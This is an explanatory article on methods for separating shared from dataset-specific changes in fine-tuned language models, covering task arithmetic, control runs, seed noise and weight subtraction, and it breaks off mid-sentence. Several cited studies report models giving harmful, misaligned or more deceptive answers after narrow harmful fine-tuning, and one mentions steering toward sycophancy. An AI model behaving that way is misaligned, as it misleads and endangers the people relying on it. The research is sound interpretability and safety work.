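# Separating shared from dataset-specific changes in fine-tuned models

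## Fine-tuning updates and the meanings of "shared"

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer might take a language model trained on a large part of the public internet and fine-tune it on medical questions and answers, or on legal contracts. This changes the model's behavior and a great many of the numbers inside it. Almost any fine-tuning would have produced some of those changes. For example, a model trained on short question-and-answer pairs will probably give shorter answers, whatever the questions were about. Other changes come from the content of the particular dataset. Anyone who wants to know what a model learned from a dataset has to separate these two kinds of change, and must first decide what counts as shared, because the data alone don't determine this.

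### What fine-tuning changes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Training sets the model's weights, which are stored in large matrices and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a text, so they depend on the text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as the residual stream. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),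 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, put one layer's work in a line (leaving out a rescaling step):

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore compare directions in the stream and pay little attention to individual entries.

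For a weight matrix W₀, the weight update is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W₀

If fine-tuning adjusts every weight, the update is as big as the model, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that much of the work on comparing updates relies on. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. An input x then produces W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the update does too. On GPT-3, where the full dimension is 12,288, an r of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, though they did not expect that to hold for every dataset. With LoRA nobody needs to subtract anything, since BA is the update. (It is the product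 that matters. Doubling B and halving A changes both matrices and leaves the update as it was.)

The other kind of change is the activation update, the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' residual streams on the same text. Unlike a weight update, which is fixed, an activation update is a separate vector for each text, token position and layer.

Comparing such objects requires cosine similarity and projection. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The projection of a vector x onto a unit vector u is (u·x)u, the part of x that lies along u. The remainder is perpendicular to u. To project x onto a larger subspace, one picks mutually perpendicular unit vectors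 that span it, projects x onto each and adds the results. This is the same as multiplying x by QQᵀ, where Q is the matrix whose columns are those unit vectors.

The third tool, the singular value decomposition, applies to matrices and writes any update as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, so are the v's, and the σ's are positive numbers in falling order. Multiplying by an activation x shows what each term does:

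ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The first term measures how much of v₁ is present in x, scales that by σ₁, and adds that much of u₁ to the output. The right singular vectors (the v's) are the update's input directions, and the left singular vectors (the u's) are its output directions. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r such terms. Two updates may have the same input directions but quite different output directions, so a statement that they "overlap" is incomplete unless it specifies which directions overlap.

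### Where the question comes from

One source is task arithmetic. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated all of a model's weights as one long vector, subtracted the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones, and called the difference a task vector. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%.

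Ilharco and colleagues' task analogies are closer to separating shared from dataset-specific changes. To classify sentiment in Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, they started with the task vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews. They then added the update from language modelling on Yelp text and subtracted the update from language modelling on Amazon text. The subtraction cancels whatever the two language-modelling updates have in common and leaves something specific to Yelp as opposed to Amazon. On the smallest model they tried, this gave 89.9% accuracy, about halfway between the 88.6% from training on Amazon labels alone and the 91.1% from training on real Yelp labels. The gains are small in absolute terms, and they tuned the scaling of the vectors on held-out data, but the difference between the two updates evidently contained usable information.

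They also measured the cosine similarities between task vectors for CLIP, an image model. Most were close to zero. The largest were among three datasets that involve recognising digits: handwritten numerals, house numbers and traffic signs. This overlap is real and reflects what the datasets contain, but only some of the fine-tuned models share it.

The other source is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside trained networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported that a team at OpenAI was working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts. The hope was to track how a model changes over training in a form that an overseer could inspect. A later survey by Barez and colleagues defines model diffing more precisely as the search for differences in features (roughly, directions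 in activation space that stand for concepts) or in the circuits that connect them. The survey lists attributing a feature in a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning itself as one of the challenges. Even if that were solved, comparing a fine-tuned model with its original would reveal all the changes fine-tuning made, without separating those specific to the dataset from those that another dataset would also have produced.

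### Two things that papers call "shared"

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) take several fine-tunes of one model and search for directions that all the weight updates write to. The part of each update in those directions is its shared component, and subtracting it leaves the "unique" component. They define shared knowledge "with respect to a pool of available task vectors", so what counts as shared depends on the pool.

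*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses "shared" to mean common across inputs within a single fine-tune, rather than common across several fine-tunes. The shared component is the average of the fine-tune's activation updates over many inputs, which gives one vector per layer. The remainder on each input is the "input-specific" component, which averages to zero by construction.

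A change can be shared in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a dataset trains a model to answer everything in French. Much of the change may be a constant push, the same on every input, so Gröger and colleagues would class it as shared. In a pool of fine-tunes on English data, nothing else would resemble it, so Damirchi and colleagues would class it as unique. Subtracting the push as generic would remove most of what the dataset taught, since Gröger and colleagues found that the constant push alone kept 88% of the trained effect for traits such as answering in a given language. It also seems possible for a change to vary with the input and still be common to every run. For example, a group of chat fine-tunes might all learn to shorten answers to easy questions but not hard ones.

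An activation update can have four parts: a change shared by all the fine-tunes that is the same on every input, a shared change that varies with the input, a change specific to one fine-tune that is the same on every input, and a specific change that varies with the input. Here, "shared component" means whatever a method assigns to all the fine-tunes being compared, and "specific component" means whatever it assigns to one of them. The "input-constant part" is an update's average over inputs.

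### An additive model and its missing piece

The simplest way to make the comparison between fine-tunes precise is to write the update from condition i, meaning one dataset with one training recipe, as a sum:

Δᵢ = S + Uᵢ + Eᵢ

S is the component shared by all conditions, and Uᵢ is the component specific to condition i. Eᵢ is seed noise, the part of the update that depends on the run's random seed. The seed is a number that determines the initial values of any new weights and the order of the data.

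Seed noise matters in practice. Hu and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA on GPT-3 twice, changing only the seed, and compared the two updates' input directions in the 48th of the model's 96 layers. The runs shared some leading directions, more in the attention block's query matrix than in its value matrix, and differed in the rest. Two random matrices shared none. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise. If S + Uᵢ stands for the average update over all possible seeds, then Eᵢ averages to zero, and the noise in the mean of n independent runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

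Any set of vectors can be written as S + Uᵢ, so the sum alone implies nothing about behaviour. It is a stronger, empirical claim that adding only S or only Uᵢ to the model would have its own separate effect on behaviour. This may not hold, because transformers are not linear in their weights. Task arithmetic offers partial support. When Ilharco and colleagues added two image task vectors together, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. When they added all eight, the best combination kept 91.2%.

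No number of repeated runs can separate S from the Uᵢ. Choose any vector V at all, add it to S, and take it away from every Uᵢ:

(S + V) + (Uᵢ − V) + Eᵢ = S + Uᵢ + Eᵢ

Every update is unchanged, so no measurement of the updates can favour one version over the other. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With k conditions in d dimensions, the noise-free updates supply kd numbers, but the model has (k + 1)d unknowns. Each additional condition adds d numbers and d unknowns, so the shortfall stays at d. The updates do determine the differences between conditions, since V cancels in Uᵢ − Uⱼ, but deciding how much of one condition's update is specific to it requires a further rule.

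Which changes count as shared depends heavily on the rule used. For example, suppose three fine-tunes of the same model give the two-dimensional updates A = (3, 2), B = (3, 0) and C = (3, 1), with no seed noise.

| Rule for the shared component | S | Specific to A | Specific to B | Specific to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| B as control run | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
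| Mean of A and C | (3, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) |

A's specific component is four times as long in the second row as in the third, although the updates are the same. When the mean of all three updates is subtracted, C has no specific component, even though its dataset pushed it upwards by 1, because C's update happens to equal the mean of this pool. B gets a downward component, although its own update has no vertical movement. Someone interpreting that component might report that B's dataset had suppressed something. A minus B is still (0, 2) in every row.

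Part of the shrinkage under the mean occurs because A is included in its own baseline. In a pool of k fine-tunes, subtracting the mean gives (1 − 1/k) times the difference between A and the average of the others. The factor 1 − 1/k is 1/2 when the pool is A and C, and 2/3 when it includes all three. Leaving A out of its own baseline removes this factor, but the result still depends on which other fine-tunes are in the pool.

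The third kind of rule fixes a common subspace, and it has a longer history in statistics. Lock and colleagues, in *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE)* (2011), separated what several kinds of measurement have in common from what is specific to each. In gene expression and microRNA data, they estimated a joint structure of rank 5 and individual structures of rank 33 and 13, respectively. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, use a model of the same form as the one above, with joint, individual and noise terms for each block of data. They prove that, without noise, the split is unique if the joint patterns are the same in every block and lie within each block's signal, the individual patterns are perpendicular to the joint ones, and no pattern appears in the individual part of every block. This uniqueness depends largely on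 the perpendicularity, which is an assumption made by the analyst.

Applied to fine-tunes, this rule also loosens the model, because S no longer has to be the same vector for every fine-tune. The fine-tunes share a set of directions, and each may move by its own amount within it. In the small case, if the shared direction is that of the overall mean, (3, 1), projecting A onto it gives (3.3, 1.1) and leaves (−0.3, 0.9) as A's specific component. This component is tilted, whereas all three rules in the table give one that points straight up.

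An "individual" component can still have something in common with other individual components. *Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* (2016) explains that JIVE makes each block's individual component perpendicular to the common components of all the blocks, but lets the individual components overlap with one another. Something that three of eight fine-tunes have in common, like digit recognition in the CLIP models, can therefore appear in the individual components of all three.

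The choice of rule depends on the question. The mean of a pool is suited to measuring how one fine-tune differs from a given collection, but the result changes whenever the collection grows. A common subspace suits model editing, where the aim is to adjust one behaviour without disturbing what the fine-tunes have in common. A control run is the most natural choice for finding what a dataset's content taught the model, because "specific" then means what would have been different had the content been replaced and everything else kept the same. If the control run has shorter answers or more training steps than the original, the specific component also includes the effects of those differences.

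## Choosing the control runs

The base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study, is the cheapest thing to compare a fine-tuned model with, because it already exists. But this comparison can't separate the effects of the dataset from those of fine-tuning in general. A control run splits the total change in two:

treated − base = (treated − control) + (control − base)

The difference between the treated and control models is the effect of the content, and the difference between the control and base models is the effect of the training recipe without that content. Comparing the treated model only with the base model gives just the sum of these two effects.

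A fine-tuned model's total change from its base model can overstate or understate the effect of what is specific to its dataset. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight models on step-by-step solutions to math problems and measured how often they then gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Another model had edited the solutions into two versions, one full of lazy habits (such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess) and a control without them. Training Mixtral-8x7B on the lazy version raised its rate of harmful answers by 36.0 points, but the control raised it by 29.2, so the habits account for only about 7 points. For Qwen3-4B, the comparison with the base model understated the habits' effect, because the lazy version raised the rate by 22.2 points while the control lowered it by 5.7, a difference of almost 28. For OLMo2-1B, the lazy version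 raised the rate by 0.3 points and the control by 1.0, so the habits appear to increase harmful answers when compared with the base model but to reduce them when compared with the control.

The causal question is what the same recipe would have done without the content of interest. If Δ(c, s) is the update from content c under seed s, with everything else in the recipe fixed, the effect of content c₁ is

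average over seeds of Δ(c₁, s) − average over seeds of Δ(c₀, s)

Here c₀ is the content that replaces the original content in the control run. A model can't be fine-tuned on nothing, so the analyst has to choose c₀, and the measured effect depends on that choice. For example, harmful medical advice has one effect relative to correct medical advice and another relative to short stories. Researchers have mostly tested controls by comparing behaviour, which is easier to score than an update, but the same reasoning applies to weights and activations.

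### The available controls

| Comparison | What subtracting it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What the model did before fine-tuning | Every effect of fine-tuning |
| Neutral data in the same format | Effects of the recipe and the format | Effects of the topic, the prompts and the answers |
| Same prompts, ordinary answers | Effects of the recipe, the format and the prompts | Every difference between the two sets of answers |
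| Same answers, shuffled across prompts | Effects of the prompts and answers taken separately | The effect of which answer goes with which prompt |
| Same data, another seed | The average effect of the data and recipe | Seed noise |

Neutral data is the easiest control to find. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful medical advice and another on creative writing, with identical LoRA settings. They then added "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of medical emergencies. The addition made the base model recommend urgent care more often (the 95% interval for the rise was 2.2 to 17.2 points) but had no detectable effect on the harmful-advice model. This insensitivity can't be attributed to the medical data, because the creative-writing model showed no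 significant response either, and the responses of the two fine-tunes differed by only −3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5. A comparison with the base model alone would have suggested that the harmful advice was responsible. It is also unclear whether creative writing causes the insensitivity, since that model's interval, −4.3 to 12.9, overlaps widely with the base model's. By contrast, the overall rate of urgent-care advice fell only in the harmful-advice model, to 2.2%, compared with 46.2% for the base model and 48.4% for the creative-writing model.

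Creative writing contains no medicine, so this control doesn't remove what a model would learn from any medical text, good or bad. A stricter control keeps the prompts and replaces only the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and on a harmless counterpart of each. Their score is the rise in misaligned answers as a fraction of the largest possible rise, averaged over up to eight kinds of behaviour. It averaged 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the 104 controls.

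One control failed. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on secure code, the harmless counterpart of a dataset of insecure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset was the only control that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model may therefore be an effect of training on code. But the other seven models scored low after training on secure code, and each model had only one run on it, so the high score may also be due to chance.

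"Ordinary" answers can differ from the originals in more than one way. Yan and colleagues also kept the inputs of their reasoning data and replaced the answers with text copied from the input. This changed the rate of harmful answers by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the reasoning data, so the wording of the questions did not cause the increase. But copying is also easier than reasoning, so this control does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of difficulty. Their two edited versions, which had similar lengths, make a cleaner comparison.

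A shuffled control keeps the answers too. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained on coding to choose between two everyday words in 5,664 prompts unrelated to code. They then trained a copy of the original model on those choices. The copy scored 51.2% on HumanEval+, a test of writing Python, against 45.9% for an exact shuffle, a control trained on the same words attached to the wrong prompts. A looser shuffle scored 46.2%, and a control trained on the original model's own choices scored 46.7%. The three controls have different flaws, so their close agreement is reassuring. The exact shuffle removed only the correct pairing of prompts and words, so that pairing must have carried the coding ability.

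Shuffling is a poor choice if the content being studied is in the answers alone. Harmful medical advice is still harmful when paired with the wrong question, so subtracting a shuffled control would remove much of the effect. Mismatched pairs are probably also harder to learn, so the control may have a higher training loss and its weights may change by a different amount.

Each control so far gives a single difference, which may itself depend on the rest of the recipe. A two-by-two design tests this by varying two things at once. For example, one could train on harmful and ordinary answers, each in a long and a short version, and calculate the interaction:

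(harmful long − ordinary long) − (harmful short − ordinary short)

If the interaction between harmfulness and length is zero, harmfulness has the same effect at both lengths, and one number describes it. If harmful answers matter only when they are long, a study that uses only short answers would find no effect. Task analogies, like the Yelp and Amazon one of Ilharco and colleagues, assume the interaction is zero and in effect predict the fourth cell of a two-by-two table from the other three.

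A cheaper version crosses the training text with the test text and needs only two fine-tunes. *Small edits, large models* (2026) gives perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text, for one model trained on animal-welfare text and another trained on control text:

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal-welfare text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
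| Trained on control text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model improved on its own material and got slightly worse on the other's, with no sign of a shared gain. If fine-tuning had only made the models better at this general kind of prose, both would have improved on both kinds of text. The first fine-tune is 4.0 lower than the second on animal-welfare text and 4.7 higher on control text, an interaction of 8.7.

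### Three studies with controls

The simplest design is a placebo, a control run that repeats the procedure without the supposed active ingredient. In their main experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on harmful medical advice and, for the placebo, on correct medical advice, using the same LoRA configuration for both. They counted how often each model recommended urgent care for the 93 emergencies by searching for key phrases.

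| Comparison | Rates of urgent-care advice | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice minus base | 10.8% and 29.0% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Placebo minus base | 36.6% and 29.0% | +7.5 | −4.3 to 18.3 |
| Harmful advice minus placebo | 10.8% and 36.6% | −25.8 | −37.6 to −14.0 |

Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the drop is specific to the harmful advice rather than a result of fine-tuning in general. This seems right, since the placebo's score rose if it changed at all. The size of the specific effect is less certain. The placebo's change is not significant, but its interval reaches 18.3 points, so it could be as large as the drop from harmful advice. If correct advice really does teach a model to recommend urgent care, then 7.5 of the 25.8 points come from the placebo's gain. The 25.8 points would still be the correct estimate of the difference between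 training on harmful advice and training on correct advice, but they would overstate the harm done by the harmful data.

They also used the placebo to test whether the third-to-last layer's role is specific to the harmful shift. Replacing the harmful model's activations at that layer with the base model's raised its urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The same replacement did not raise the placebo's rate, which they take as evidence that the role is specific. But the placebo's rate fell from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the base model's 29.0%. The fall is not significant. If it is real, the replacement moves any fine-tuned model back towards the base model, and the layer contains the changes made by fine-tuning, whether harmful or not.

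İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used shuffled pairs as a placebo to test whether a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, can learn from descriptions of what went wrong in failed programs. İşcan trained one LoRA adapter on 1,964 pairs, each matching a task and its failed program with the right error description. The placebo adapter was trained on the same tasks and descriptions, shuffled so that no task kept its own description. Each model had four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks, and İşcan counted the tasks on which at least one attempt passed the public tests. İşcan had preregistered that the first adapter must beat both the base model and the placebo by at least four tasks before any gain could be credited to the content of the descriptions. An adapter that beat only the base model would have shown an effect of form, such as practice with the layout of the data.

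The adapter with the correct pairs solved 8 tasks, the base model 8 and the placebo 10. Neither requirement was met, so the study does not support the idea that the error descriptions taught the model anything, but it is also only weak evidence against it. The test İşcan used counts only tasks that one model solves and the other does not. The two adapters differed on only four tasks, one in favour of the correct pairs and three in favour of the placebo. Even if all four had favoured the correct pairs, the p-value would have been 1/2⁴, or 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. İşcan says the result does not establish that the two adapters are equivalent.

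In the third study, *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) varied the treatment in both directions and repeated every condition with five seeds. They wanted to explain why English speakers accept "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". One theory is that speakers treat frequent exposure to the usual form as evidence against the other. They measured how much higher GPT-2's surprisal was for the unusual form than for the usual one, in bits per word, and how fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter model on 5,000 sentences changed this difference.

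| Condition | What the training data did | Change (mean ± standard deviation over seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Tripled the usual form for ten verbs | +0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Attenuated | Made both forms equally common | −0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Reverse | Tripled the unusual form | −0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Control | Gave balanced data for ten other verbs | +0.03 ± 0.03 |

The measure barely changed in the control, so fine-tuning on template sentences has little effect on it. It rose in all five amplified runs, by between 0.66 and 0.84 bits. Subtracting the control's change leaves an increase of about 0.70 bits. The standard deviation of the difference between one amplified run and one control run is about 0.08 bits, so seed noise can't explain the effect. Using conditions that push the measure in opposite directions also rules out the explanation that all fine-tuning raises it.

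Guo and colleagues rely more on the amplified effect being larger than the reverse effect, which they say follows from the theory but not from mere sensitivity to frequency. This is less convincing because, as they acknowledge, GPT-2 had already seen the usual form far more often, so the amplified data reinforced an existing tendency while the reverse data worked against it. Oddly, making the two forms equally common also had a larger effect than tripling the unusual one. This may be because a rare form can still be the rarer of the two after tripling, in which case the reverse condition was a weaker change than its name suggests.

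### How a control fails

Control data can teach a model part of what the treatment teaches, as the secure-code data may have done for Ministral. This makes the treated-minus-control difference too small. The difference alone doesn't reveal the problem, but comparing the control with the base model does, because the control has moved in the same direction as the treated model. Control data can also teach the opposite, which makes the difference larger. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, deception scores rose by 0.429 in the harmful fine-tunes and fell by 0.114 in the controls, so about a fifth of the 0.543 difference comes from the controls becoming more honest. The control-minus-base change should therefore always appear next to the main result.

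A control can also fail by removing too much. İşcan ran a companion experiment that used prompts instead of training, with a placebo prompt meant to leave out only the facts about the error. The first version also left out the task, so any sensible prompt would have beaten it. İşcan caught this in a pilot run and corrected it. The corrected placebo solved 12 of the 40 tasks, while the prompt with real error information solved 10. An implausibly bad control is a sign of this problem, and reading a few of its training examples or prompts is usually enough to find the cause.

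Differences in length, difficulty or learning rate are harder to spot, because the control may behave normally. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, harmful answers rose by an average of 0.94 points after training on plain arithmetic, 0.96 after a set of competition problems and 4.96 after multi-step word problems. All three are harmless math data that could pass as neutral, but a study of another reasoning dataset would estimate a dataset-specific rise about 4 points lower with the word problems as its control than with the arithmetic. A control trained at a lower learning rate moves less far along the directions that all the fine-tunes share, so part of the shared component doesn't cancel and remains in the specific component. The specific component then points partly along the control's own update.

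Such mismatches are easy to check for by comparing the two runs' training losses, answer lengths, numbers of steps and update sizes. General ability should be compared too, since a damaged model can give bad answers without being misaligned. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, the harmful fine-tunes lost 1.36 points on ability tests and the controls gained 0.14. Changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in misalignment, at −0.27 or closer to zero for the four behaviours they checked, so lost ability could explain little of the gap in misalignment.

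If runs can't be matched completely, the next best option is to balance their differences across the groups being compared. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways to train a model, using runs on different numbers of processors. Each method had one run on four processors and two runs on two, so any effect of processor count that was the same for both methods cancelled in the difference between their averages and only added to the spread between runs.

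A control may also start from a different model. If the treated run starts from weights W₀ and the control from W₀′, then

W_treated − W_control = (ΔW_treated − ΔW_control) + (W₀ − W₀′)

The last term does not depend on either dataset. Two downloaded fine-tunes can easily differ before the first training step if one began from the instruction-tuned version of a model and the other from the pre-trained version. With LoRA, one can switch off both adapters and compare the outputs, which should be identical if the starting models match. İşcan similarly confirmed that the base model's output came back byte for byte.

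### How many runs are enough

A single treated run and a single control run will differ even if the content has no effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and compared datasets and recipes by the accuracy of one run each. When they later trained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had attributed to the data or the recipe from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

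The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. To detect a true difference D between two conditions in 90% of studies, at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / D)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For D = 6.3 points, the largest effect they had hoped to confirm, this comes to about 11 runs per condition. For D = 3.2 points it comes to about 40, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

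The formula depends on the estimate of σ, and three runs estimate it poorly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the 95% interval for σ at 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that range, the number of runs needed to detect a 6.3-point difference goes from 3 to about 400. The formula also assumes normally distributed noise, but two good runs and one bad one look more like the results of a training recipe that occasionally fails.

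Pooling estimates of seed noise from several conditions gives a better estimate and is reasonable if the noise is similar in all of them. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with repeated runs for five conditions. Its stricter rule counts a difference between two runs as real only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of such differences. That standard deviation is √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ at 4.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by more than 12 points.

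Large effects need far fewer runs. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, the two methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050 in the share of problems solved at the first attempt, while one seed differed from the average of the other two by at most 0.0015, so three runs of each method were plenty. Guo and colleagues' five seeds were also more than enough to separate their amplified condition from the control. Three runs per condition seem a reasonable minimum when the effect is likely to be several times the noise. If the effect turns out to be smaller, researchers should add runs before interpreting it.

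Giving the treated run and its control the same seed, as Domingues and colleagues did, is sensible but probably removes little of the noise. The evidence comes from pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Fixing either one left most of the spread. Apparently a small disturbance to training is enough to produce most of the variation, and replacing every answer in the dataset is a large one. The 104 pairs of runs in the study by Domingues and colleagues are better protection against noise, because they make the average difference believable, though not the result for any particular model and dataset.

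Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires repeating the runs, not just adding test prompts. The interval of −37.6 to −14.0 in the medical placebo study reflects variation between prompts, and would be no wider if the next training run gave a quite different result. Ciaperoni and colleagues did repeat the harmful fine-tune with three seeds and got rates between 8.6% and 10.8%, so seed noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 25.8 points unless the placebo varies much more between seeds. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times with new prompts, a new teacher and a new shuffled control, using three seeds each time. All 15 differences were positive, averaging 4.8 points. Changing the shuffle each time also guards against the chance that one particular shuffle was unusually bad.

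Seed noise depends on what one measures. In the three runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the reasoning was in Greek every time and its typical length varied only from 132 to 152 words. Three seeds could therefore be enough for one measurement and too few for another on the same models. Two runs that behave alike may also have moved their weights in partly different directions, so the seed noise of an update has to be estimated by comparing the updates from repeated runs.

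## Subtracting one weight update from another

The simplest way to use a control run is to subtract its weights from those of the treated run. This takes minutes and requires no data. The difference is harder to interpret, because removing a component from a weight update doesn't always remove its effect on the model's behaviour.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues edited models by adding a multiple of a task vector, τ_t = θ_t − θ₀, where θ₀ and θ_t are the model's weights before and after fine-tuning on task t:

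θ_new = θ₀ + λτ_t

Setting λ to 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a value between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version of the change. A negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction, which they call negation. To combine tasks, they added several task vectors and then scaled the sum.

Subtracting a task vector can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on one task with little effect on its general accuracy. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reports this for a large CLIP model fine-tuned separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs. When each task vector was subtracted in turn from the original model, average accuracy on the targeted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in every layer left accuracy on the targeted tasks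 at 60.9%, so the effect depends on the task vector's direction as well as its length.

Negating a task vector removes the whole update, including any part that another dataset would also have produced. After fine-tuning on toxic internet comments, GPT-2 Large produced toxic text 57% of the time, and it presumably also learned to write like an internet commenter. Negating the task vector reverses both changes, so we can't tell from the resulting fall in toxicity how much of the vector was about toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments from the same collection, which would make a good control. Subtracting the task vector from that run from the toxic one would cancel whatever both runs learned about internet comments in general.

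### Subtracting the mean of a pool

With several fine-tunes of one model, the mean task vector τ̄ can serve as the shared component. The specific component of fine-tune i is then

τᵢ − τ̄ = θᵢ − θ̄

where θ̄ is the average of the fine-tuned weights. The original weights cancel, so this works even for someone who doesn't have the original model.

Researchers have mostly used mean subtraction for model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a merging method called CART, which subtracts the average model from each model and merges low-rank versions of the differences. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) also subtracts the mean, but for compression. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the differences and keeps only the top p directions, with p coefficients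 for each model. This reduces storage for n models of r numbers each from rn numbers to p(r + n) + r, which is about 30% of the original for 20 large models and five directions. Both methods only need the mean to be a convenient starting point for rebuilding or combining the models, so their success is weak evidence that the mean contains what fine-tuning teaches in general.

One side effect of subtracting the mean update is that the remainders must add up to zero, which makes them point away from each other. If k updates have dataset-specific components that are perpendicular and equally long, every pair of remainders has a cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1). For three updates this is −0.5, which could easily be mistaken for a real opposition between datasets.

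The other side effect is that large updates dominate the mean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, found that supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for good answers. Suppose a pool has one supervised update, 5a, and three reinforcement-learning updates, b, c and d, where all four letters are perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting the mean from b gives

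0.75b − 1.25a − 0.25c − 0.25d

The largest part of b's supposedly specific component is now the supervised update with its sign reversed. Scaling all updates to the same length before averaging would prevent this, but it would discard differences in how much each fine-tune changed the model.

### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering replaces the pool with a single fine-tune in the opposite direction. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, credit the method to Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger. It has three steps:

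1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that requests a trait, such as sycophancy. Ask again under a system prompt that requests the opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune the original model separately on each set of answers, using LoRA. This gives the weights θ⁺ and θ⁻.
3. Compute w = θ⁺ − θ⁻ and add a multiple of it to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

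Both fine-tunes start from θ₀, so w is also the difference between their task vectors. In the additive model,

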